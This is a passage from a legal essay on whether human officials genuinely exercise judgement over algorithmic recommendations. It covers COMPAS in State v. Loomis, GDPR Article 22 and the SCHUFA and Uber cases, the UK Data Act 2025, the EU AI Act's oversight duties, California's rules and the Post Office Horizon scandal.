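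Loomis challenged the sentence under the constitutional guarantee of due process, or fair procedure. He could check the 21 answers about his criminal record that appeared in the report, but he could not find out how the program weighed them, because Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, treats its formula as a trade secret. He also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, while COMPAS only compares a defendant with a group of people with similar histories.

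In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence and allowed judges to continue using COMPAS risk scores under certain conditions. Judges may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017.

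The court relied on guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department, which predicts that staff will disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases because the tool does not account for some circumstances. The department wants staff to override the score in those cases, and the court expected judges to use their discretion in the same way. This comes close to allowing judges to use the software only if they keep an open mind.

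The conditions are hard to apply. If a judge would have chosen probation without the score but chooses prison after seeing it, the score has determined whether the defendant goes to prison, however many other factors the judge considered. If the score never changes a judge's decision between the two, it has no effect on who goes to prison. Yet the court also approved of using low scores to divert offenders who would otherwise go to prison, which lets the score determine whether they are imprisoned. The conditions make more sense as a limit on how much weight a judge gives the score, but the sentence imposed does not show how much weight the judge gave it.

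Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately because the majority had used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. She said that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it for the sentence. In ordinary English, however, a judge who considers a high score and becomes more confident in a prison sentence has relied on it to some extent.

The court applied its conditions lightly in Loomis's own case. At a later hearing, the sentencing judge said that he had used the score to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. The judge's statement is some evidence of that, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But the judge made the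 statement after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people are poor at telling how much a number has influenced them.

### Whether a written warning can preserve discretion

The Wisconsin court also ordered that any report containing a COMPAS score carry a written warning. The warning must list the limits on the score's use and should add five cautions: the company keeps its method secret, the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals, some studies suggest that COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

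Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested this remedy in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment, which has the same title, reports that 878 Americans with jury experience assessed fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their decisions about bail. Participants did not get better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings in plainer language or adding that the predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

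These participants were not judges, and deciding bail differs from sentencing. Vaccaro and Waldo's COMPAS experiment used a warning modelled on the Wisconsin court's wording, and it made no significant difference to accuracy either. Zerilli and colleagues are more hopeful, citing emerging evidence from simulated trials that telling judges about the relatively low accuracy of risk tools may counteract some of the effects of automation bias. Warnings may therefore reduce the weight people give to scores in general.

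Discretion requires more than the five cautions, which are the same for every defendant and so do not help a judge recognise when a score is wrong. A judge who followed them might discount every score slightly, right or wrong, and still not consider the individual defendant. A caution specific to the case would be more useful, such as a note that the program did not take into account the defendant's new job or his treatment for addiction.

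A standard warning can even make deference harder to challenge. Loomis's report already carried a note from the corrections department that scores should not determine whether someone goes to prison. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin took this note as showing that the sentencing judge was aware of the limitation, and it upheld the sentence even though the judge had not seen the five new cautions. If a warning in the file is enough to show awareness, an agency can protect its decisions by including one in every file, whether or not anybody reads it.

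In her separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Shirley Abrahamson would have required a judge who considers a risk tool to explain on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence. She acknowledged that trial courts are busy, but judges already have to explain how they use their discretion. Written reasons would give an appeal court something to review and allow the defendant and the public to follow the decision.

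Her proposal suits the purpose better than a warning, because the judge has to produce something rather than merely receive it. The difficulty, which she described herself, is that the lawyers on both sides had few answers when her court repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked. A trial judge with less time and no better information might end up copying a standard paragraph about the tool from one sentencing to the next. The question of relevance would be harder to answer that way, because the judge would have to connect the score with something about the defendant.

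### Experts, guidelines and consistency

Officials routinely rely on experts, and nobody expects a benefits officer to repeat a doctor's examination before she accepts the report. A defender of decision support could argue that if she may defer to the doctor, she may also defer to a program with a better record. A precise policy is also lawful, as Lord Reid accepted, and one could regard a well-tested program as a very precise policy.

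This objection succeeds for questions of fact, because an official has sound reasons to accept a prediction from software with a good record. But a prediction rarely determines what she should do. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin pointed out that COMPAS deals with the risk of reoffending and the need for treatment, while a sentence also has to serve purposes such as punishment and deterrence. A judge could fully accept the score and still have most of the decision to make. Similarly, the chance that a debtor will repay and who was at fault for the debt are both relevant to whether to cancel it. Most doctors can also explain their opinion if the official asks, whereas Northpointe declined to explain its formula.

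The argument from consistency is harder to answer. People in the same position should receive the same treatment, and officials who depart from a common standard may do so for bad reasons, such as the prejudice that seems to have influenced pretrial decisions in Kentucky. Viscount Dilhorne relied on a similar idea when he rejected the suggestion that British Oxygen deserved a grant because it bought cylinders in bulk, since a firm that bought a few of the same cylinders would then get nothing. The Wisconsin court worried that too much in criminal justice had depended on a judge's intuition or an official's habits.

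But a program treats people alike only in the respects that it measures. One debtor with a score of 0.72 may have lied about her income, while another with the same score had an employer who reported it wrongly. Giving both the same answer ignores this difference. Lord Reid's test deals with this reasonably well, since it lets an agency decide ordinary cases by rule and requires it only to listen when somebody has something new to say. Decisions remain largely consistent if officials write down their reasons for departing from the rule and apply them to the next person in the same position.

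A legislature that values consistency above everything else can also remove the discretion, either by replacing "may" with "must" or by providing for a program to make the decision, as the Australian Parliament did for business names. Both options are compatible with the public-law argument, which is only that an agency may not make that choice on the legislature's behalf.

### What a claimant could prove

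Courts cannot observe what an official was thinking, and they usually presume that she did her job. In Wisconsin, a defendant who says that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The court in the Pintarich case knew what Celantano had been thinking because he told it, and his account helped his employer. By contrast, an official accused of rubber-stamping has an incentive to say that she considered the file carefully.

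Judges have always had to infer from outward signs whether an official has exercised judgement. Lord Reid accepted that a decision might be so unreasonable as to show that the official had never genuinely exercised her discretion. That is of little use to someone whose refusal looks plausible, as refusals produced by decision-support software normally do. But the software may also keep kinds of records that were not available in Lord Reid's time.

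Suppose a housing agency decides it has overpaid a woman by £1,800. By law, an official may cancel the debt if recovering it would be unfair. The woman asks the official to do so and sends a two-page letter in which her employer admits misreporting her wages. The software, which does not process letters, recommends full recovery. The official confirms the recommendation, the woman goes to court, and the agency has to hand over its records.

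| What the records contain | What the claimant would argue | How the agency might reply |
|---|---|---|
| The official opened the request at 10:14:05 and confirmed the recommendation at 10:14:43 | Nobody can weigh the fairness of a debt in 38 seconds | She read the papers the day before, or a colleague had summarised them |
| Nobody opened the employer's letter | The official could not have considered the most important fact | She read a paper copy |
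| The official confirmed all 1,200 recommendations she received that year, in 40 seconds each on average | She always follows the software | Most requests were simple and the recommendations were sound |
| The decision says that she "considered all the circumstances" and does not mention the employer | The reasons are standard wording | The law does not require her to discuss every document |

The 1,200 confirmations are probably the weakest evidence, although they look the most dramatic. They took the official a little over 13 hours over the year, which may alarm a judge. She would have departed from the software 120 times if she had disagreed at the 10% rate that Wisconsin's corrections department predicts for its staff. But agreement alone does not show that she stopped exercising judgement, and the claimant has to show what happened in her own case. The figures would be much stronger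 evidence if an audit had found plainly wrong recommendations among those the official confirmed.

The 38 seconds are better evidence, because they concern this decision, but their value depends on what else the official did. The agency should be able to produce the colleague's summary or a record of the earlier reading. If it can produce neither, a judge could reasonably conclude that the official made up her mind when she saw the recommendation.

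The unopened letter is the claimant's best evidence. The judge does not have to guess what the official was thinking, because the official cannot have weighed a document she never saw. The letter also meets Lord Reid's test exactly, because the claimant had something new to say and the agency did not listen. The written reasons do not mention the employer, which supports the same conclusion and makes it harder for the agency to claim that the official had read the letter on paper.

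The case would be much harder for the claimant if the log showed that the official had opened the letter for 20 seconds. She could no longer say that nobody had looked at it. She would have to show that the official looked without being open to persuasion, and the log would not help her prove that. The written reasons would then matter most. If they explained why the employer's mistake did not make recovery unfair, the claimant would probably lose, even if the official had deferred to the software and found the explanation afterwards. This deference would be very difficult to prove if software had drafted the explanation for the official.

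If the claimant wins, the court will normally send the request back for a fresh decision, and a different official may still refuse to cancel the debt. The agency might also argue, as the state of Wisconsin did in Loomis, that the result would have been the same. But the judge in that case could say that he had weighed the crime and the criminal record himself, whereas an official who never opened the employer's letter cannot say what she would have decided after reading it.

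## When human involvement counts in data protection and AI law

Someone who challenges an unconsidered decision under public law has to prove what the official failed to do. Data protection law can put that burden on the organisation instead. In the European Union the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. The GDPR has applied to companies and most public bodies since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind Article 22 to a French law of January 1978 on automated processing in court decisions about human behaviour.

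### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a claim for housing benefit has a legal effect. Rejecting a loan or job application may not, but the GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of online credit applications and recruitment without human intervention as decisions significant enough to be covered.

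Three exceptions allow an organisation to leave a decision to the computer: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must then be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. An agency authorised by statute could therefore refuse claims automatically and provide a human reviewer only for people who ask. That reviewer would start from the computer's refusal and might be just as tempted to confirm it.

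The word "solely" is a bigger weakness because, read literally, it stops the rule from applying as soon as a person has any part in the decision. In the invented example, the agency could argue that it had not automated any decisions because its official spent 13 hours confirming the 1,200 recommendations.

If the official's click takes the decision outside Article 22, the claimant loses the protection of the ban. She also can no longer count on the GDPR's rights to human intervention and to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. She keeps whatever appeal national law allows, but an inattentive official could leave her worse off than a fully automated decision would.

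### More than a token gesture

European data protection regulators tried to close this gap in guidelines adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's regulator, the AEPD, repeats the test that oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

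Under the guidelines, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the computer's recommendation and takes other factors into account. The decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result.

"Actual influence" is an awkward test, because an official who weighs every file but agrees with every recommendation has not changed any result. The guidelines make sense only if influence includes being open to changing the result, which exercising judgement also requires.

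The requirement to consider all the relevant data is stricter. An official who reads the payslips but not the employer's letter fails it, even though she has used some judgement. This part of the regulators' test therefore covers people who check less because of the software as well as people who stop judging altogether.

The guideline does not bind courts, and it left much unsettled. The Dutch data protection authority was still seeking views on the subject more than seven years after the guideline's adoption. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

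### A credit score that counted as the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), applied Article 22 without examining the human reviewer. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay debts and supplies the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

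She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to act against the company, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision.

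If the lender's refusal were the only step that counted as a decision, there might be no one obliged to explain the score. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it because it had decided nothing, and the lender would not have the information to do so. The lender might also argue that the refusal was not fully automated because an employee had approved it.

The CJEU avoided this result by applying the conditions of Article 22 to SCHUFA's calculation. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness, and SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The court based its assessment of the score's effect on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so that the score plays a "determining role", producing it is already a decision under Article 22.

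The court thus placed the decision at an earlier stage, when no person was involved. A bank employee's later use of judgement no longer affected SCHUFA's own position. The judgment did not make credit scoring unlawful, but SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden for a ruling on whether German law provided one.

It remains unclear how strongly a lender must draw on a score. A high refusal rate does not show how much the score influenced a bank's decisions, because staff might have refused most of the same applicants on the basis of payslips and bank statements alone. Similarly, VioGén's 95% agreement rate does not show how far the software influenced the police. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how banks behaved. The CJEU therefore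 did not have to deal with this problem.

The court also did not settle what happens when one organisation both calculates the score and makes the final decision. Its answer concerned a score sent to a third party, and it reasoned partly that neither company would otherwise have to explain the score. That reason is weaker for a housing agency that runs its own software, because the agency has the information itself. But the agency could avoid Article 22 in much the same way, by calling the score preparatory and having an official confirm it. The court's concern about circumvention would support treating the agency's score as the decision too, although the judgment does not require this.

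A later CJEU ruling strengthened the right to an explanation. According to Rijo, the court held in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they claim the answer is a trade secret, they must put that claim before an authority or court. Knowing what the software considered can help a person show that an official added nothing to it, though the explanation will not reveal what the official did.

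### Uber's human reviewers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal directly examined the human role in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their work through the app. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. When they asked for information about the decisions, Uber replied that its Risk team in Kraków, Poland, had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged possible fraud.

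According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, the court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court could not point to any case in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and then used the conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent. The summary ends by stating that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts this reasoning. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's analysis, reports that the court treated the decisions as solely automated. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry by an EU agency, also records that the court rejected Uber's argument that a human was in the loop.

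The court therefore asked whether Uber could show that its reviewers had done something of substance. That test helps people who cannot see how an organisation makes its decisions. Without it, the woman whose official never opened her employer's letter would have to build a case from the agency's records, which she would first have to obtain. If a court followed the Amsterdam approach, the agency would have to produce evidence that its officials actually reviewed claims, not just a general description of its procedures.

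The court did not specify how far beyond symbolic the review must go. Contact with the driver mattered in a case where Uber had little other evidence, but it cannot be the whole test. A reviewer who spends half an hour comparing trip records may exercise more judgement than one who telephones a driver and reads from a script. Contact is still good evidence, because it gives the driver a chance to provide information the software lacks.

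The Amsterdam and SCHUFA tests can also lead to different results. A lender's staff might telephone every applicant with a low score, read the documents carefully and still refuse almost all of them. Their review is much more than symbolic, so the lender's decision would probably fall outside Article 22. But if the lender still draws strongly on the score, producing that score would be a decision by the company that supplied it.

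### The fine of 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for a related practice, making automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, and for telling drivers too little about those decisions. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that this would be the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October, when the EDPB, the EU's board of data protection regulators, published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

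The fine does not clarify the token-gesture test. CNIL, the French regulator, worked with its Dutch counterpart on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. The Kraków team's work raised the harder question of whether people who were present had added anything.

The case does bear on when a human must be involved. The Dutch regulator objected to temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and to both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Sterling reports that Uber said the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Even if Uber is right about the permanent deactivations, the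 regulator treats a temporary suspension as a decision in its own right, because the driver loses income immediately. On that view, a careful review a week later comes too late to make the suspension a human decision.

Recruitment will probably provide the next large test. The EDPB has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement work in 2027, according to Privacy Track's December 2026 article *Automated Recruitment*. A recruiter who can reject a candidate with one click, and rarely has a reason to disagree with the software, is in much the same position as the housing official.

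### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which regulators and the CJEU read as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The Commission's text would instead list when an organisation may make such decisions, largely repeating the existing exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent.

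The proposal's main substantive change concerns contracts. At present, an organisation will find it hard to argue that automating a decision is "necessary" if it could reasonably have a person make the decision instead. Under the proposal, an automated decision could qualify as necessary for a contract even if a person could also have made it. A bank with enough staff to assess every loan application could then rely on the contract exception more easily. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would not settle when an official's confirmation of an automated result counts as human involvement.

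The original article was still the law in October 2026, when Rijo described the Commission as having "tried" to change how regulators read it. The proposal is separate from the omnibus on AI, which has already become law and changed the AI Act's timetable.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 in the UK version and put the regulators' idea into the legislation. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

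This is clearer than Article 22, because a token confirmation plainly does not meet it. But the Act does not define "meaningful". With Parliament's approval, the government can make regulations specifying that certain cases do or do not count. Those regulations could add useful detail, such as a rule that a reviewer must have access to the claimant's documents to count as involved, but they could also let a minister declare a doubtful form of review sufficient.

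The Act also makes it less important whether human involvement counts. For most significant decisions, it drops the general ban and allows full automation if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule remains for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

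A British agency whose officials merely confirm scores may need to add safeguards, while a similar agency in the EU might be acting unlawfully unless an exception applied. British organisations therefore have less reason to pretend that a person made the decision, but they still have some, because the safeguards are not required when human involvement is meaningful.

The section of the Act that sets the general test also sets a much weaker one for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives a human being no opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who confirms every recommendation unread has had that opportunity, so the decisions would not count as automated. They very likely would under the general test, which requires a person to exercise judgement, not just have the opportunity to do so.

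The ICO consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. It expected to publish the final version that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Under the draft guidance, employers should thoroughly assess the level of human involvement and be cautious about letting software make final decisions rather than only analyse candidates' data, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

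The ICO also spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, and that they did not realise this, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is. But a rule that relies on employers to recognise automated decisions will not protect candidates when an employer wrongly believes that its recruiters are deciding.

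### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the design and use of AI systems, so it applies to decision support even when a person makes the final decision. Article 14 concerns "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses job applicants, creditworthiness or entitlement to public benefits, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to:

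- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act names as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt its operation, for example with a stop button.

Automation bias, an idea from aviation psychology, is now part of EU law. The AI Act pays particular attention to it in systems that give information or recommendations to human decision-makers, but only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. An official could describe the bias accurately and still confirm every score, never using her power to disregard one. Evidence is needed to show whether this kind of oversight works, because the text of the Act cannot guarantee it.

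Article 14 also does not require a person to consider every case. People can oversee a system by watching its results and intervening when something goes wrong. The exception is AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. An organisation may not act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the Act allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate verification is important, since Skitka's pairs of students, who monitored the same instruments together, made as many errors as students working alone.

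Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A benefits agency must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell claimants if it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

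These duties address some of the reasons officials defer. The Polish clerks had formal authority to change a jobseeker's profile, but critics said the clerks feared trouble with their supervisors. A regulator could reasonably ask whether clerks in that position have the "authority" and "support" that Article 26 requires. The article does not mention time, so an agency that gives an official 200 scored files a day might claim that her training and override button are enough. The better reading is that support includes enough time to look at the file.

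Providers cannot easily avoid the Act by arguing that an official makes the decision. A system on the high-risk list may fall outside the category if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task, but it always remains high-risk if it profiles people. A housing score built with machine learning would therefore be high-risk even if an official made the final decision. Software that only follows rules written by people may not be AI under the Act, so a scheme like Robodebt could fall outside Articles 14 and 26 but still come under Article 22 of the GDPR.

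The Act's list of banned practices also uses the word "solely". It bans the use of AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. This wording is more precise than Article 22 because it specifies what the human assessment must be based on.

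Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind most of the organisations discussed here. They were due to apply to the listed uses, such as benefits, credit and recruitment, from August 2026, but the omnibus on AI postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the change had entered into force.

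### California

California's privacy regulator has adopted one of the most detailed definitions of human involvement. Its rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" received final approval in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, Rijo reports. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to change the result.

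An official who reads only the score would fail this test, even if she understood the score perfectly. The definition sensibly sets no minimum rate of disagreement with the system, but it requires actual analysis, which is harder to prove than training or authority. The rules apply to private businesses, so a California benefits agency would not have to follow them.

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relied primarily on software, a person would have had to review the output and gather other relevant information. A 2026 California measure again targets firing decisions made by AI alone. A ban on AI deciding "alone" has the same weakness as one on "solely" automated decisions unless it also specifies what the person must do. The vetoed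 bill addressed this weakness better than Article 22 of the GDPR does.

### What each law requires of the person

The table includes the regulators' reading of Article 22 because the article does not describe the human involvement. Under the AI Act, the duties fall on the provider and the deployer, and the overseer has no separate duty to use the powers given to them.

| Law | What it requires of the person | Where it applies |
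|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Make more than a token gesture, with the authority and competence to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| UK Act of 2025, general test | Be meaningfully involved in taking the decision | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| UK Act of 2025, intelligence services | Have an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | Decisions by the intelligence services |
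| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand the system, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output | High-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Have the competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system | Organisations that use high-risk AI, from the same dates |
| California's privacy rules | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision | Significant decisions by businesses, from January 2027 |
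| California's 2026 measure | Take part, so that AI does not decide alone | Firing decisions |

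## Deference built into an institution's rules

An institution can make people defer to a computer even if they don't trust it. The institution can hold them to whatever sum the computer shows, give reviewers no reason or time to disagree, or require anyone who doubts a result to prove it wrong. Training or a better screen design might reduce automation bias in individual officials, but neither would do much to reduce deference that comes from a contract, a target or a rule of evidence.

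### The Post Office's missing money

In about September 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, used it to record transactions. If Horizon showed that a branch should hold £4,000 more than the postmaster could find, the Post Office generally treated the difference as a real loss and demanded the money from the postmaster.

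Some of these losses had never happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that bugs in Horizon could create false losses and gains. Some Post Office employees also knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make such errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

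Williams has not yet published the evidence behind that finding. The first volume of his report covers the harm to postmasters and their compensation. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), he wrote that the other five volumes were still some months away and that he had begun to warn the people he intends to criticise, who may reply before he settles his conclusions.

The postmaster was the first person able to question a shortfall, because she knew what transactions had taken place at her counter. But the Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters over apparent shortfalls and ended the contracts of many. Those it reinstated usually had to accept liability for the missing money. To keep her business, a postmaster might therefore pay a sum she was sure she didn't owe. Her payment would look like an admission, and a manager who saw many of these payments could take them as a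 sign that Horizon was reliable.

The criminal courts offered little protection. Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales, and prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland also relied on Horizon. Prosecutors used its data as evidence that money was missing, and therefore that a crime had occurred, by arguing that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the loss. The inquiry estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people. Another 50 to 60, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted.

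Many defendants probably faced charges of both theft and false accounting. Their lawyers would have told them that a theft conviction would probably send them straight to prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting would probably bring a suspended or community sentence. An innocent postmaster could therefore have a strong reason to plead guilty. If she did, there was no trial at which anyone could test Horizon's figures.

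Parliament overturned around 900 convictions by legislation in 2024. By the end of September 2026, Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

### The presumption that the computer worked

English law also made Horizon hard to challenge. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer-produced document had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The prosecutor also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate.

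The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal this rule. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had complained that prosecutions could fail over technical requirements, and it "got its way". The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The justice ministry's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), summarises the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

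In principle, a defendant need only show that the software may not have been working correctly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. But campaigners for reform argue in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* that she is unlikely to be able to get the evidence she needs without access to the system. A postmaster could show that her own records disagreed with Horizon, but a postmaster who had taken the money could show the same thing. A court needed to know about Horizon's bugs to distinguish the two cases, and the people who knew about them worked for the supplier and the prosecutor.

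The presumption does not explain everything that went wrong. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), a record of a House of Lords debate, includes Lord Beamish's account of June Tooby, a postmistress who used Capture, an accounting program that predated Horizon. She represented herself in court and told the judge why she thought the computer was wrong. According to Beamish, the judge dismissed the idea out of hand. If that account is right, he went further than even the later presumption would have required, because the presumption allows a court to hear evidence of a fault.

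The Capture cases also raise doubts about how much section 69 would have helped. Courts convicted people on evidence from Capture in the 1990s, when the section was still in force. By May 2026 the commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice had sent three cases involving pre-Horizon software to the Court of Appeal and was reviewing around 30 more, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*. The Post Office is contesting all three appeals. If the court overturns those convictions because the software was unreliable, the cases will show that the stricter rule in section 69 did not reliably protect defendants.

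### Attempts at reform

The justice ministry asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested limiting any reform to material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out material that a device merely captures, such as photographs and text messages. This distinction is sensible, since a prosecutor should not have to prove that a phone works before showing a jury a text message. The ministry would also leave out breathalyser readings, which is less convincing because the device calculates the figure.

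In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69. The next month she offered a more flexible rule, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Courts could have accepted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied it was reliable. The amendment would also have abolished the presumption. Prosecutors could have used routine records without extra work, but a postmaster who disputed a shortfall could have made the Post Office show that Horizon was reliable.

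She withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, so it did not change the presumption. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the postmasters, said the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run. He objected that this would leave in place the "absurdity" of presuming computers are reliable, and asked what would happen in civil courts. This gap matters because the Post Office recovered money from many postmasters without prosecuting them.

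Successive governments have resisted changing the presumption because almost every criminal case involves some computer evidence, and proving its reliability could cause long delays. Arbuthnot replied that criminal courts had not ground to a halt in countries with stricter rules, citing examples the minister herself had given him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict process for authenticating evidence. These examples show that stricter rules are workable, but not how much delay they cause or how many errors they prevent. Chakrabarti's March proposal would have caused less delay than a return to section 69 because it required proof only when someone raised a reasonable challenge.

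Neither the presumption nor section 69 fits software that deals in probabilities. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* makes this point and calls both rules "simply outdated". Even when the invented housing software works as its designers intended, most of its warnings concern correct claims. A court that presumed the software was working correctly would therefore learn nothing about whether a particular claimant had made an error. The claimant would need to know how often the software's warnings are wrong, and a new rule could require the agency to disclose this before relying on a warning.

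### Dutch childcare benefits

In the Netherlands, parents could receive a monthly advance towards childcare costs, and the tax authority later checked what they were entitled to. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk that they contained errors. Staff then examined those with the highest scores by hand.

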